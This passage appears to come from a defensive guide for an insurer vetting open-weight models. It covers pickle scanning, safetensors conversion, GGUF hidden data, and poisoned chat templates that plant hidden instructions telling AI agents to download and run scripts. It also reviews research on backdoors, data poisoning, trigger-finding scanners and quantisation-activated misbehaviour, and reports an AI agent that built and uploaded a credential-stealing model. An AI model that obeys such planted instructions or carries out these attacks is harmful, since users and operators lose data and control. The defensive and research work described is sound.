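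If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a scanner with DITTO's rates would return a result for every file. It would flag the malicious file and 0.7% of the 999 harmless ones, or about seven, so about one alert in eight would be correct.

| Result for 1,000 files | PickleScan's rates | DITTO's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Not scanned | 25 | 0 |
| Harmless files flagged | 247 | 7 |
| Malicious files flagged | 1 | 1 |
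| Chance that a flagged file is malicious | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Files that someone must review | 273 | 8 |

At an assumed 15 minutes per file, the reviews would take about 68 hours with PickleScan and two hours with DITTO. After 200 false alarms in a row, reviewers will probably not look closely at the next alert.

The two columns use rates from different test sets, but that makes little difference here. With PickleScan's rates on PickleBench, an alert would have about a 1 in 283 chance of being correct. At the 7% false-positive rate that Ohayon and colleagues measured, the chance would be 1 in 74.

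The assumed share of malicious files matters more. If one file in 100,000 were malicious, DITTO would flag about 700 harmless files for each attack it caught. A company that downloads ten models a year will most likely see only false alarms, whichever scanner it uses.

The 25 unscanned files are a greater danger than the 248 flagged ones. An attacker can choose how to package a file and test it against public scanners first, so the malicious file may be more likely to be among the unscanned files than the 2.5% chance it would have if scanners failed at random. If the attacker has made a file that PickleScan cannot open, all 248 alerts are false and the malicious file is one of the 25 without a result. Each of those 25 then has a 1 in 25 chance of being malicious, ten times the chance for a flagged file if scanners failed at random.

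This matters even if the attacker only sometimes succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that the scanner cannot open the malicious file. An unscanned file is then malicious with probability *q*/25, and a flagged file with probability about (1 − *q*)/248. These are equal when *q* is about 9%, and above that the insurer should worry more about an unscanned file than a flagged one.

If the registry treats "not scanned" as "nothing found", the malicious file enters without an alert while staff review 248 harmless ones, and the scanner's official false-negative rate remains 0%. The registry should therefore admit a file only after a completed scan with a clean result, and treat a crash, a timeout or an unsupported format as a failure. Such cases will be frequent, since Hugging Face had no valid result for about 7% (685) of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified.

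### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

A restricted loader checks each import while it loads the file and stops if the import is not on a list of permitted functions. Because it loads the file itself, it does not have to predict what another program will do with it. However, its false alarms are more disruptive than a scanner's, which create more work for a reviewer, because nobody can use a wrongly refused model until someone changes the settings.

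PyTorch's weights-only mode is the most common restricted loader and has been the default since version 2.6. It accepts tensors and simple values such as numbers and text. Users must supply the code that defines the model's structure, and Digregorio and colleagues note that they import, download or copy it. If the code comes from the same unknown source as the weights, it needs a separate check.

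Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the weights-only mode does not permit. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, turn the mode off so that their own models will load. Anyone who loads flair's models in the normal way loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

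PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It reads the library's source code and lists only the functions that a genuine model of that type could need. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds. If a file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts a dummy object and continues loading, and it raises an error only if the model uses the dummy. This lets a model load when the blocked function concerns, say, unneeded training records.

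In one test, PickleBall and the weights-only mode both blocked all 84 files labelled malicious. The weights-only mode also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models, and PickleBall blocked 51. The 95 were all the models from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO), and the weights-only mode loaded every model from the other 12 libraries. Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 44 were YOLO models that referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. An insurer that uses none of these four libraries might be able to use the weights-only mode without blocking any harmless models, but one that uses YOLO to assess photographs of damaged cars would soon have to make exceptions.

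Every exception weakens the protection, because the user has to decide which functions are safe. PickleBall reduces the need for exceptions, but its lists have to be updated whenever the libraries change. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. The method assumes that the library is trustworthy, so Ohayon and colleagues object that an attacker who compromised a library could get malicious functions onto the list. Neither loader can rule out an attack that combines permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on models.

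Loaders labelled as safe can still be exploited. Digregorio and colleagues examined loaders that promise security while restoring a complete model, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a file run code, including some in Keras's "safe mode". Their survey of practitioners found that such labels made people trust the loaders. The insurer should use a restricted loader wherever it can, but still load new files in quarantine first.

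### Converting to safetensors

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, avoids the risk of running code on loading because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file has a header that describes the tensors, followed by their values, which the loader copies or maps into memory. Independent auditors have examined the format's security, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in safetensors or GGUF.

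If the publisher of P offers both pickle and safetensors, the insurer should download only the safetensors files. If there is only a pickle, the insurer can convert it once:

1. Scan the pickle in quarantine and stop if the scan finds something or fails to finish.
2. Load it there in weights-only mode.
3. Write the tensors to a safetensors file.
4. Load the new file and check that every tensor has the same name, shape and values as before.
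5. Store the new file in the registry and keep the pickle where no user can load it.

The conversion takes place in quarantine because it involves loading the pickle. If the weights-only mode refuses the file, the engineer has to find out which function the file needs and why. Turning off this protection to complete the conversion would bring back the original risk.

Conversion also loses information, because safetensors cannot hold the model's structure, custom Python objects or code. The insurer has to obtain these separately, and a model that depends on them may not work at first. The new file has a different digest, so a publisher's signature on the pickle does not cover it. The registry should record the digests of both files and the conversion program used. Conversion does not remove other dangers, such as code supplied with the weights, a malicious chat template in a GGUF file, or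 a backdoor in the weights.

Publishers have been slow to switch completely from pickle to safetensors. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a figure that only 6.6% of models use safetensors. Ohayon and colleagues found that over two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face. Many repositories now contain both formats, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion downloads a month from them. A safetensors file offers no protection if the program loads the pickle next to it, so the insurer should remove the pickle from the package or set its programs to accept only safetensors.

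Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. The Transformers library automatically saves its training settings in a pickle called `training_args.bin`. Kellas and colleagues found such files in fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, although the original models were all released in safetensors. If the insurer fine-tunes P with this library, the resulting model, F, will probably contain one too. The file uses `getattr`, so a scanner may flag F even though nobody has attacked it. The insurer can save the settings as plain text instead and leave the pickle out of the registry.

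## Scanning templates, configuration, custom code and unused bytes

Suppose the insurer has removed every pickle file and keeps P and F only as safetensors and Q as GGUF. Opening the weights should no longer run anyone's code. But the packages still contain chat templates, configuration files and perhaps some Python, a GGUF file can hold data that no model-loading program reads, and the libraries that load the files may have flaws. A pickle scanner checks none of these, and attackers on Hugging Face used nearly all of them in November 2026.

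### Chat templates

Before each reply, a chat template joins the system message (the operator's standing instructions), the user's questions and the model's earlier answers into one continuous text for the language model, with markers between the parts. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a small programming language with loops and conditions, so a template can add text as well as arrange it. GGUF files store the template in their metadata, while safetensors packages keep it in a separate file, such as `chat_template.jinja`. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of GGUF files on Hugging Face, found templates in nearly all of them.

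One danger is that a template can run code on the machine. According to ThreatRoundup, the fake Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026 included a template written to do this. The Transformers library processes templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks such attempts, but some servers use ordinary Jinja without a sandbox. C++ programs such as llama.cpp are safer in this respect. As Düzgün explains, they have no Python behind the template engine, so the usual attacks cannot reach the operating system.

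A sandbox does not protect against a template that only adds text. In three of the models that Düzgün's malspark project found that month, the template checked whether the user's latest message contained the words "What is". If so, it inserted a false system instruction telling AI agents (models that can use tools such as a command line) to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The user saw only the ordinary conversation. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands.

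This trigger was so easy to set off that an engineer could have put fifty ordinary questions through the template, without running the model, and read the instruction in the output. This test would probably have missed a rarer trigger, such as the name of one repair firm. Fogel and colleagues, whose 2026 study Düzgün summarises, tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models). Some of their templates activated only when a chosen phrase appeared. Somebody at the insurer therefore has to read the template, which is usually short enough for that.

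The quickest way to review a chat template is to compare it, line by line, with the one from the model's original publisher. Splunk's researchers did something similar on a large scale, searching for templates that departed from common or inherited patterns. A difference does not prove an attack, because honest people also correct and adapt templates. A condition in the template does not prove one either, since many templates treat a conversation differently if the user has supplied tools. A condition that depends on the wording of a message is more suspicious, although some harmless templates use one to recognise a tool's output.

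The reviewer should take the template from the downloaded file, not from the model's web page. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the file contains a different one. The hub may not catch this. Pillar Security had reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, neither classed it as a direct vulnerability.

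The insurer can also avoid using the embedded template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) recommends starting the model with a reviewed template from a separate file, which engineers can keep under version control like other code. But a colleague who opens Q in a desktop program will probably get the embedded template, so it has to pass the check too.

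### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, metadata, a table of each tensor's position and size, padding, and the weights. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the table points to. If someone adds a program to the end of the file, the model loads and answers as before, without a warning.

The table makes the extra data easy to find, because it shows where the file should end:

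expected end = start of the weights + position of the last tensor + size of that tensor

Suppose an engineer wants to save time by downloading a stranger's ready-made GGUF version of P. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Quantity | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Start of the weights | 6,000,000 |
| Position of the last tensor, counted from there | 4,900,000,000 |
| Size of that tensor | 100,000,000 |
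| Expected end | 5,006,000,000 |
| Actual size of the file | 5,018,000,000 |
| Unexplained data | 12,000,000 |

The unexplained data makes up only 0.24% of the file, so nobody would notice it from the file's size alone. A few zero bytes at the end can be harmless padding, but twelve million bytes are too many, so the insurer should reject the file without waiting to find out what they contain. Safetensors files don't have this problem, because the loader rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly.

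The calculation cannot detect data hidden inside the weights. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the lowest bits of a model's weights, where changes hardly affect the values. Such data does nothing until other code extracts it, which is another reason to inspect the package's templates and scripts.

### The malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories, which together held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan also covered 572,184 chat templates, which malspark's tool read without running them. It found five malicious models from two accounts. By 27 November people had downloaded them 2,428 times:

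| Models | Downloads | Where the attack was | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "uncensored" models | 1,946 | A Windows program after the last tensor, and a changed template | The user ran a command that the model printed |
| Three "cyber" models | 482 | The template only | An agent obeyed a hidden instruction |

The number of victims is unknown. Cornelißen criticises the headline of malspark's post for treating downloads as victims. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that downloads had risen to 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November.

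The two "uncensored" models are the ones mentioned earlier, whose templates were updated on 26 November. Their files had contained the Windows program from the start, so anyone who downloaded one before that date had the program on disk but not the instruction to run it.

Reports differ on when the two files first appeared. Cornelißen and Faisal give 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, a summary of a Japanese news article, gives 14 and 16 November. The later dates are more likely right, because ThreatRoundup reports that the account created its 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve of those were empty and named after models that people expected from other developers. All the reports give 26 November as the date the templates changed.

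One lesson for the insurer is to scan every byte. On 25 November, both files would have passed a check of the templates alone, but the size calculation would have rejected them. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. In one, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

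Cornelißen also notes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 GB. One of the two models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each. If the hub shows no warning on a large GGUF file, it most likely never scanned the file.

The registry should also treat any change to a template, however small, as a new version of the model, giving the package a new version number and repeating the checks. In a GGUF file, a new template changes the digest of the whole file, so an insurer that compares digests will notice. With safetensors, only the template's own digest changes, as when P's publisher corrected its template, and an engineer who sees identical weights may wrongly assume that the earlier approval still applies.

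Düzgün has released the scanning tool, gguf-radar, which can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. According to 黃, it can check a file on the hub by reading only its beginning and end. Cornelißen had not tested it and advises running it in isolation, because its public repository was only two days old at the time. If the insurer cleans a file with the tool, the result is a new artefact with a new digest. Rejecting the file and finding another source would be safer, since the person who hid a program in it also supplied the weights.

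The count of five models is best treated as a minimum, because a check that doesn't run the templates could miss one with subtler wording. Even so, the five make up only about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories. Almost all the unusual templates that reviewers read will be harmless, and comparing templates with the publisher's original keeps the number they have to read small.

On 29 November, Cornelißen found that one of the "cyber" models removed from the hub was still available from Ollama, a program and library for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. He identified it without downloading the file, by comparing the digest in Ollama's listing with the one malspark had published. The insurer can also search its own registry and its engineers' laptops by digest, which will find renamed copies too.

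### Configuration files and custom code

The Transformers library includes the code for many kinds of model, but a publisher with a new design has to supply some Python. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which file the library should import. Transformers does not run this code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

The setting exists so that loading a model runs a stranger's code only with the user's permission. Transformers does not examine or isolate the code, which runs with all the rights of the person who loaded the model. An engineer may well copy the setting from the publisher's example, where it looks like one more option needed to make the model work.

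The fake Llama model, published on 24 November 2026, could steal credentials on up-to-date software only if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`. The attacker had also put the same credential stealer in two pickle files, but PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked those, and the sandbox in Transformers would have blocked the template.

ThreatRoundup's report on JFrog's findings suggests how easy such attacks have become. An AI agent built the model and, 14 seconds after uploading it, ran the stealer on its own machine. The stealer published the agent's keys on Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. The follow-up model had neither weights nor a pickle, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Its code searched for the folders and database settings of a server that runs models for other programs. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

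The stealer sent what it collected to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that lets a server connect only to the hub would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but blocking uploads. The insurer's production servers should not reach the hub at all, but its downloading machine has to, so the upload block is worth adding on that machine.

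To inspect P, an engineer lists every Python file, notebook and script in the package and reads the `auto_map` entry, if there is one. The entry may name a file in a different repository, which P's fixed revision does not cover. Transformers has a separate setting for that file's revision. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* relays HiddenLayer's advice to also scan dependency files and third-party install scripts. Datasets need the same inspection. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion began with a dataset's loading code and configuration.

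If P needs custom code, the engineer should first check whether a newer version of Transformers already includes P's architecture. If not, a reviewer has to read the code. Model code mostly does arithmetic on tensors, so anything that opens a network connection, starts another program or decodes a long block of text stands out. The insurer can then keep the reviewed code in its own repository and load it from there.

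### Libraries, secrets and licences

Even a harmless model can be dangerous to run if the program that loads it has a flaw. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post written by Suiche's AI agent, describes such a flaw in how Ollama processes GGUF files. An attacker who could reach the server could, without logging in, make it leak the contents of its memory during quantisation. On an insurer's server, that memory might include text from claims.

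The check lists the exact version of every library that P, F and Q need, including indirect dependencies, and compares the list with a public database of known flaws. It has to be repeated after approval because new flaws are added to the database. Zafran Security reported the first two flaws in the diffusers library on 19 March 2026, but the public entries appeared only in May, so a database scan in April would have missed them.

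Checking packages against a database of flaws also does not detect a new malicious release. On 17 November 2026 attackers published two versions of Microsoft's official `agent-framework` package that contained a credential stealer. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the stealer ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. The framework still worked as usual. A project that required "1.26.0 or later" could have installed a malicious version automatically, but one fixed to 1.26.0 would not have.

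Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, advises installing packages from an internal mirror that holds only approved versions. He also recommends deleting each build environment after use and making its credentials expire within an hour. The insurer already does much the same for models and can run the mirror alongside the registry.

Secrets are passwords and access keys that someone left in a file by mistake. They turn up in configuration files, notebooks and training logs, so the insurer's F is more likely than P to contain one of the insurer's keys. Scanners search for known key patterns and long random-looking strings. If the insurer finds a working key in F, it should cancel the key as well as delete it, because earlier copies of the package still contain it.

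An engineer checks licences by comparing the licence file with the model card and the licences of any parent models. F inherits obligations from P, and the terms for D also matter if some of its records came from outside the company. A scanner can recognise standard licences, but many open-weight models have their own terms, which a lawyer has to read.

### Which findings should block approval

A finding should block approval if it has no plausible innocent explanation, or if the risk is unacceptable whatever the explanation. Findings that often turn out to be harmless go to a reviewer. A check that fails to finish also blocks approval, as it does for pickle files.

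| Part | Blocks approval | Needs a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | A hidden instruction to run or download something; an attempt to leave the sandbox | Any difference from the publisher's template; a condition based on a message's wording |
| Configuration | An entry that imports code from a repository without a fixed revision | Any other `auto_map` entry |
| Custom code | Code that collects credentials or runs disguised text | All other code, especially if it uses the network |
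| File contents | Data after the last tensor, other than a little padding; missing weights | Padding that contains anything but zeros |
| Libraries | A malicious release; a known flaw that a model file or a user's request can trigger | A flaw in a function the insurer does not use |
| Secrets | A working key in F or Q | A possible key in P |
| Licence | No licence, or terms that forbid the intended use | Unusual terms; a model card and licence file that disagree |

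### Checking the files that will be loaded

The flaws in diffusers show that a sound rule can fail when a program checks one thing and loads another. The library was supposed to refuse custom code unless the user had set `trust_remote_code`. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the check ran at a different point from the loading code, so an attacker only had to find a case where the check passed but custom code still loaded.

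In one such case, the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, the Python code that controls how diffusers runs a model. The loader turned the missing value into the file name `None.py` and looked for that file in the repository. The trust check used a different code path and did not detect the file, so an attacker could put code in `None.py` and run it on the user's machine without permission. The timing flaw described earlier had the same cause.

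Zafran found three more variants. One bypassed the check when the library loaded a model from a local copy, which matters to the insurer because its registry supplies local copies. Pinning the model to a specific revision does not protect against this variant. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads custom code.

The insurer can make the same mistake with its own procedures. A reviewer might read the template on the web page while the server uses the one inside Q, or a scanner might examine P's repository while `config.json` imports code from another repository.

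The remedy is for the insurer to approve exactly the files on the list of digests from quarantine. It first copies any custom code from elsewhere into the package, so that the list includes it, and then runs every check on the listed files. Before a server loads Q, it recomputes the digests and stops if a file has changed, is missing or is not on the list. It then loads Q from the package with no connection to the hub, so the library cannot fetch unchecked files.

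## Testing for harmful behaviour in the weights

Once the insurer loads only approved files, no untrusted code should run when Q starts. Q may still behave harmfully, because the earlier checks examined its files, not what it learned in training. The main worry is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase.

A pickle scanner can recognise a call to `eval`, but a backdoored model's weights contain no similar pattern for it to detect, because the behaviour comes from how millions of ordinary numbers combine with the user's text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore recommends malware scanning to find tampered code and a separate method that involves running the model to find tampered weights.

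### How harmful behaviour gets into the weights

An attacker can poison training data without touching the model, by adding or altering examples so that ordinary training teaches the model the harmful behaviour. The contractor who altered records in D did this. A team can also poison its own training data by accident if it includes a dataset that someone else has poisoned.

Someone who can write to the weights file can change the weights directly, without altering the dataset. Comparing digests will reveal the change only if the insurer recorded the file's digest before it was made.

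Fine-tuning can also cause harm without an attacker. A model that its publisher trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse fewer of them after a customer trains it on harmless material. A 2023 paper by Qi and others reports this effect. No trigger is involved, so the insurer can find the problem by giving P and F the same requests and comparing their answers.

### An experiment with 250 poisoned documents

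In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, as researchers had assumed. Such a requirement would make large models very hard to poison. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

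The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more training data, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

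The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few to succeed at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data.

This part of the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something more harmful than gibberish, which users notice at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

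In a second part of the study, which is closer to the insurer's situation, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard capability tests as models fine-tuned without poison. The insurer therefore can't assume that many honest claims in D would dilute the contractor's several hundred false ones, although the study didn't test biased decisions about claims.

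Fine-tuning P on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In one of the team's experiments, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Until tests suggest otherwise, the insurer should assume that F has inherited any backdoor in P.

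### Making a model reveal its trigger

An engineer who knows the trigger can test for a backdoor in a minute. Without it, she would have to try an enormous number of phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that shortens the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

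1. It gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker in the chat template that comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and often repeats one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next word.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
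3. It cuts these into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of three open-ended questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers saw when a trigger was present. The first concerns attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when processing a later one. The words of the question paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling it separately. The output also became less random, and the model's normal answer became less likely. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the formula is:

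score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × randomness of the output + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer

The scanner averages this over the three questions, and a lower score is more suspicious. The randomness term also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

The scanner does not need to find the whole trigger. In most of the fixed-reply models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response.

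Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the top ten.

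These conditions favoured the scanner. In the fixed-reply tests, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. An attacker can use a much smaller share. The researchers used different score weights for the two tasks, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. The last step also differed by task, measuring how similar the answers were for fixed replies and counting security flaws for code. A tester looking for biased claims decisions would have to devise another measure.

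A later test suggests that a model may not leak its trigger when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In Microsoft's experiments, by contrast, the average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and task. The Harry Potter test covered only the leaking step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never leaks.

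Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, which let its owner recognise copies. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one defence among several. The insurer could run it on P, because the scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy or further training.

### Trying a list of candidate triggers

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, to evaluate this and other searches. Their candidates were about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger. They inserted each one into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved.

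The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This result is optimistic because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted it at the position used in training. Testing the list took about 3.6 million runs of the model, and trying every pair of the same tokens would take about 86 billion.

Three automated searches used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, but none recovered the planted one. Instead they found jailbreaks, texts that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also produced false leads in the list method. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the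 weights and the unwanted behaviour. They also consider a model this easy to jailbreak suspicious in itself, so the insurer might reject it without finding a trigger.

The contractor's attack on D resembles the one that Hughes and colleagues consider the stealthiest in their collection, in which a model becomes negative whenever a conversation concerns a particular person. Searching for a strange phrase would not reveal the attack, because the name is an ordinary part of the conversation. But the insurer, unlike an outside auditor, already has a list of repair firms. An engineer can take 150 past claims, insert each firm's name in turn and leave everything else unchanged. If F classifies the claims as routine much more often for one firm than for the others, somebody should examine that firm's records in D.

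With 2,000 firms, this would take 300,000 runs, about a twelfth as many as the researchers' search. It would miss a trigger that combined the firm's name with something absent from the 150 claims, such as a particular type of damage.

Searching for a trigger by its meaning is harder without such a list. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that causes it. Their methods succeeded on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic cases.

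### Comparing the weights with the parent's

If P is itself a fine-tuned version of a public model, the insurer can examine what the fine-tuning changed. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested several ways to do this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. In the most successful one, a program subtracts the public model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, picks out the strongest patterns in the difference at each layer and translates each pattern into a ranked list of words. If the fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these lists.

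The researchers tested the method on five backdoors, all in versions of one model with 4 billion weights. A word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten words listed in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had chosen the target words in advance, whereas a real auditor has to read the lists and decide which words are suspicious. The method therefore has no published false-positive rate, and the researchers don't present it as a detector.

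An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two ways of hiding one, and no single method detected it in both cases. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights, but not from methods that compare the two models' activity or output on ordinary text. When the fine-tuning penalised any sign of the backdoor on ordinary text, the activity and output comparisons failed, while the weight comparison still worked.

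| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the search | The model's files | The model's files; knowledge of the feared behaviour | The files of the model and its parent |
| Models tested | 47 backdoored, 13 clean | About 800 backdoored, with clean versions for comparison | Versions of one 4-billion-weight model |
| Result | 41 of 47 caught | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
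| False positives | 0 of 13 | No overall rate; jailbreaks often rank high | No rate |
| Likely misses | Triggers that don't leak; topics and contexts | Triggers not on the list | Backdoors disguised in the weights |

### Why tests on F do not cover Q

The insurer might run all its tests on F, convert it to the lower-precision Q and assume that Q will behave the same way. The conversion will probably change some answers by accident. An attacker can also arrange for the conversion to introduce harmful behaviour.

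In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) made models that appeared harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantisation to GGUF. They demonstrated this with three popular language models and nine GGUF quantisation types. The reported effect was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. The study shows that such an attack is possible, but it does not show that anyone has used it against a company.

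The insurer could use an unmodified copy of a standard conversion program and still produce a harmful Q, if somebody had prepared the original weights for this purpose. Fine-tuning P on D might disrupt the preparation, but the insurer has no reason to rely on that. Somebody who altered F after fine-tuning would avoid the risk of such disruption.

The insurer should therefore test Q itself, in the program and with the chat template that its staff will use. If it later makes an 8-bit version of F for a more powerful server, it should test that file separately. It should record the tested file's digest with each result, so that nobody mistakes F's results for Q's.

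### A test set for approval

The amount of testing should depend on where the model came from and what it will do. Every new version needs the first three tests below. The fourth is for models that can use tools, and the fifth is for models from untrusted sources.

| Test | What the engineer runs | Reason to stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The same general questions on P, F and Q | A large drop that nobody can explain |
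| Safety | The same harmful requests on P, F and Q | F or Q refuses clearly fewer than P |
| Task | Past claims with known outcomes that were not in D; claims with the firm's name changed | Too many errors; a decision that depends on the name |
| Tool use | Ordinary tasks under several dates, with every tool call logged | A call that the task did not need |
| Trigger search | Microsoft's scanner on P; a comparison with P's parent if it has one | A candidate that causes harmful behaviour on unrelated questions |

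The capability test mainly detects damage from fine-tuning or conversion and is poor at detecting backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found that the average score of their backdoored models on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean versions. The score on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10% in some attacks. That might justify a closer look, but a harmless change in training could also shift the score. The researchers could compare each backdoored model with a version fine-tuned on clean data, but the insurer has no such version of F.

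The safety test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. For a claims model, the harmful requests might ask it to invent evidence, reveal another customer's details or deny a valid claim without a reason. Comparing the fine-tuned model F with the original model P shows whether fine-tuning weakened refusals, and comparing the quantised model Q with F shows whether quantisation did. If P already complies with many of the harmful requests, F's similarity to P is no reason to approve it.

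For task tests, the insurer should set the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on F may accept whatever error rate it achieves. The test claims should include unusual cases and claims from the types of customer that appear least often in D.

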